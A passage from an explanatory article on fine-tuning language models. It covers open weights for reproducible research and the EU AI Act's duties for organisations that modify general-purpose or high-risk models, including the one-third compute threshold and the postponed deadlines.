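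Political scientists who want to sort thousands of news reports about conflicts can fine-tune a general model on their own labels without specialised infrastructure. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* argues that this approach will be good enough for more and more tasks. Thomson Reuters plans to release a smaller version of its model for non-commercial academic use, which would let law faculties test the company's claims.

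Researchers have an extra reason to prefer open weights. If a paper relies on a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, other researchers generally won't be able to repeat its experiments after January 14. A group can avoid this problem by publishing an adapter for an open-weight model, along with the exact version of the base model.

### EU rules for organisations that modify a model

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that an organisation that trains someone else's model further becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Its duties are then limited to documenting the changes and the new training data. However, Orrick's *Downstream Modification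 of GPAIMs* (2025) says that if the original counts as posing systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to do so too, which brings further duties.

Developers don't always publish how much computation they used to train a model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* gives the fallback thresholds for such cases, which are a third of $10^{23}$ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of $10^{25}$ for one with systemic risk. A support team's training will fall far below both. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through 5,000 examples of 500 tokens on a model with 8 billion parameters takes about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, roughly 280,000 times less than the lower threshold. Thomson Reuters' 200 billion tokens of continued pre-training would reach a third of the original training computation only if Qwen was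 first trained on fewer than 600 billion tokens, and large models are typically trained on many trillions.

The one-third rule is the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Orrick also notes that it is unclear under the guidelines whether several small modifications are counted together, so it recommends keeping a running total. It adds that a company that puts a modified model on the market under its own name may become the provider even below the threshold. The travel company would have little to worry about if it used its model only to draft replies, but it should take legal advice before selling the model to other travel companies under its own brand.

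A separate rule, with no computing threshold, covers AI systems for high-risk purposes such as recruitment and education. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the travel company used its support model to rank job applicants, a new prompt could be enough to change the system's purpose and trigger this rule, even without any training.

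The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and until August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and new chatbots must now tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. As of June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still writing its guidelines on what counts as a "substantial" modification, so a hospital or university planning a high-risk use should start keeping records of each round of training now.
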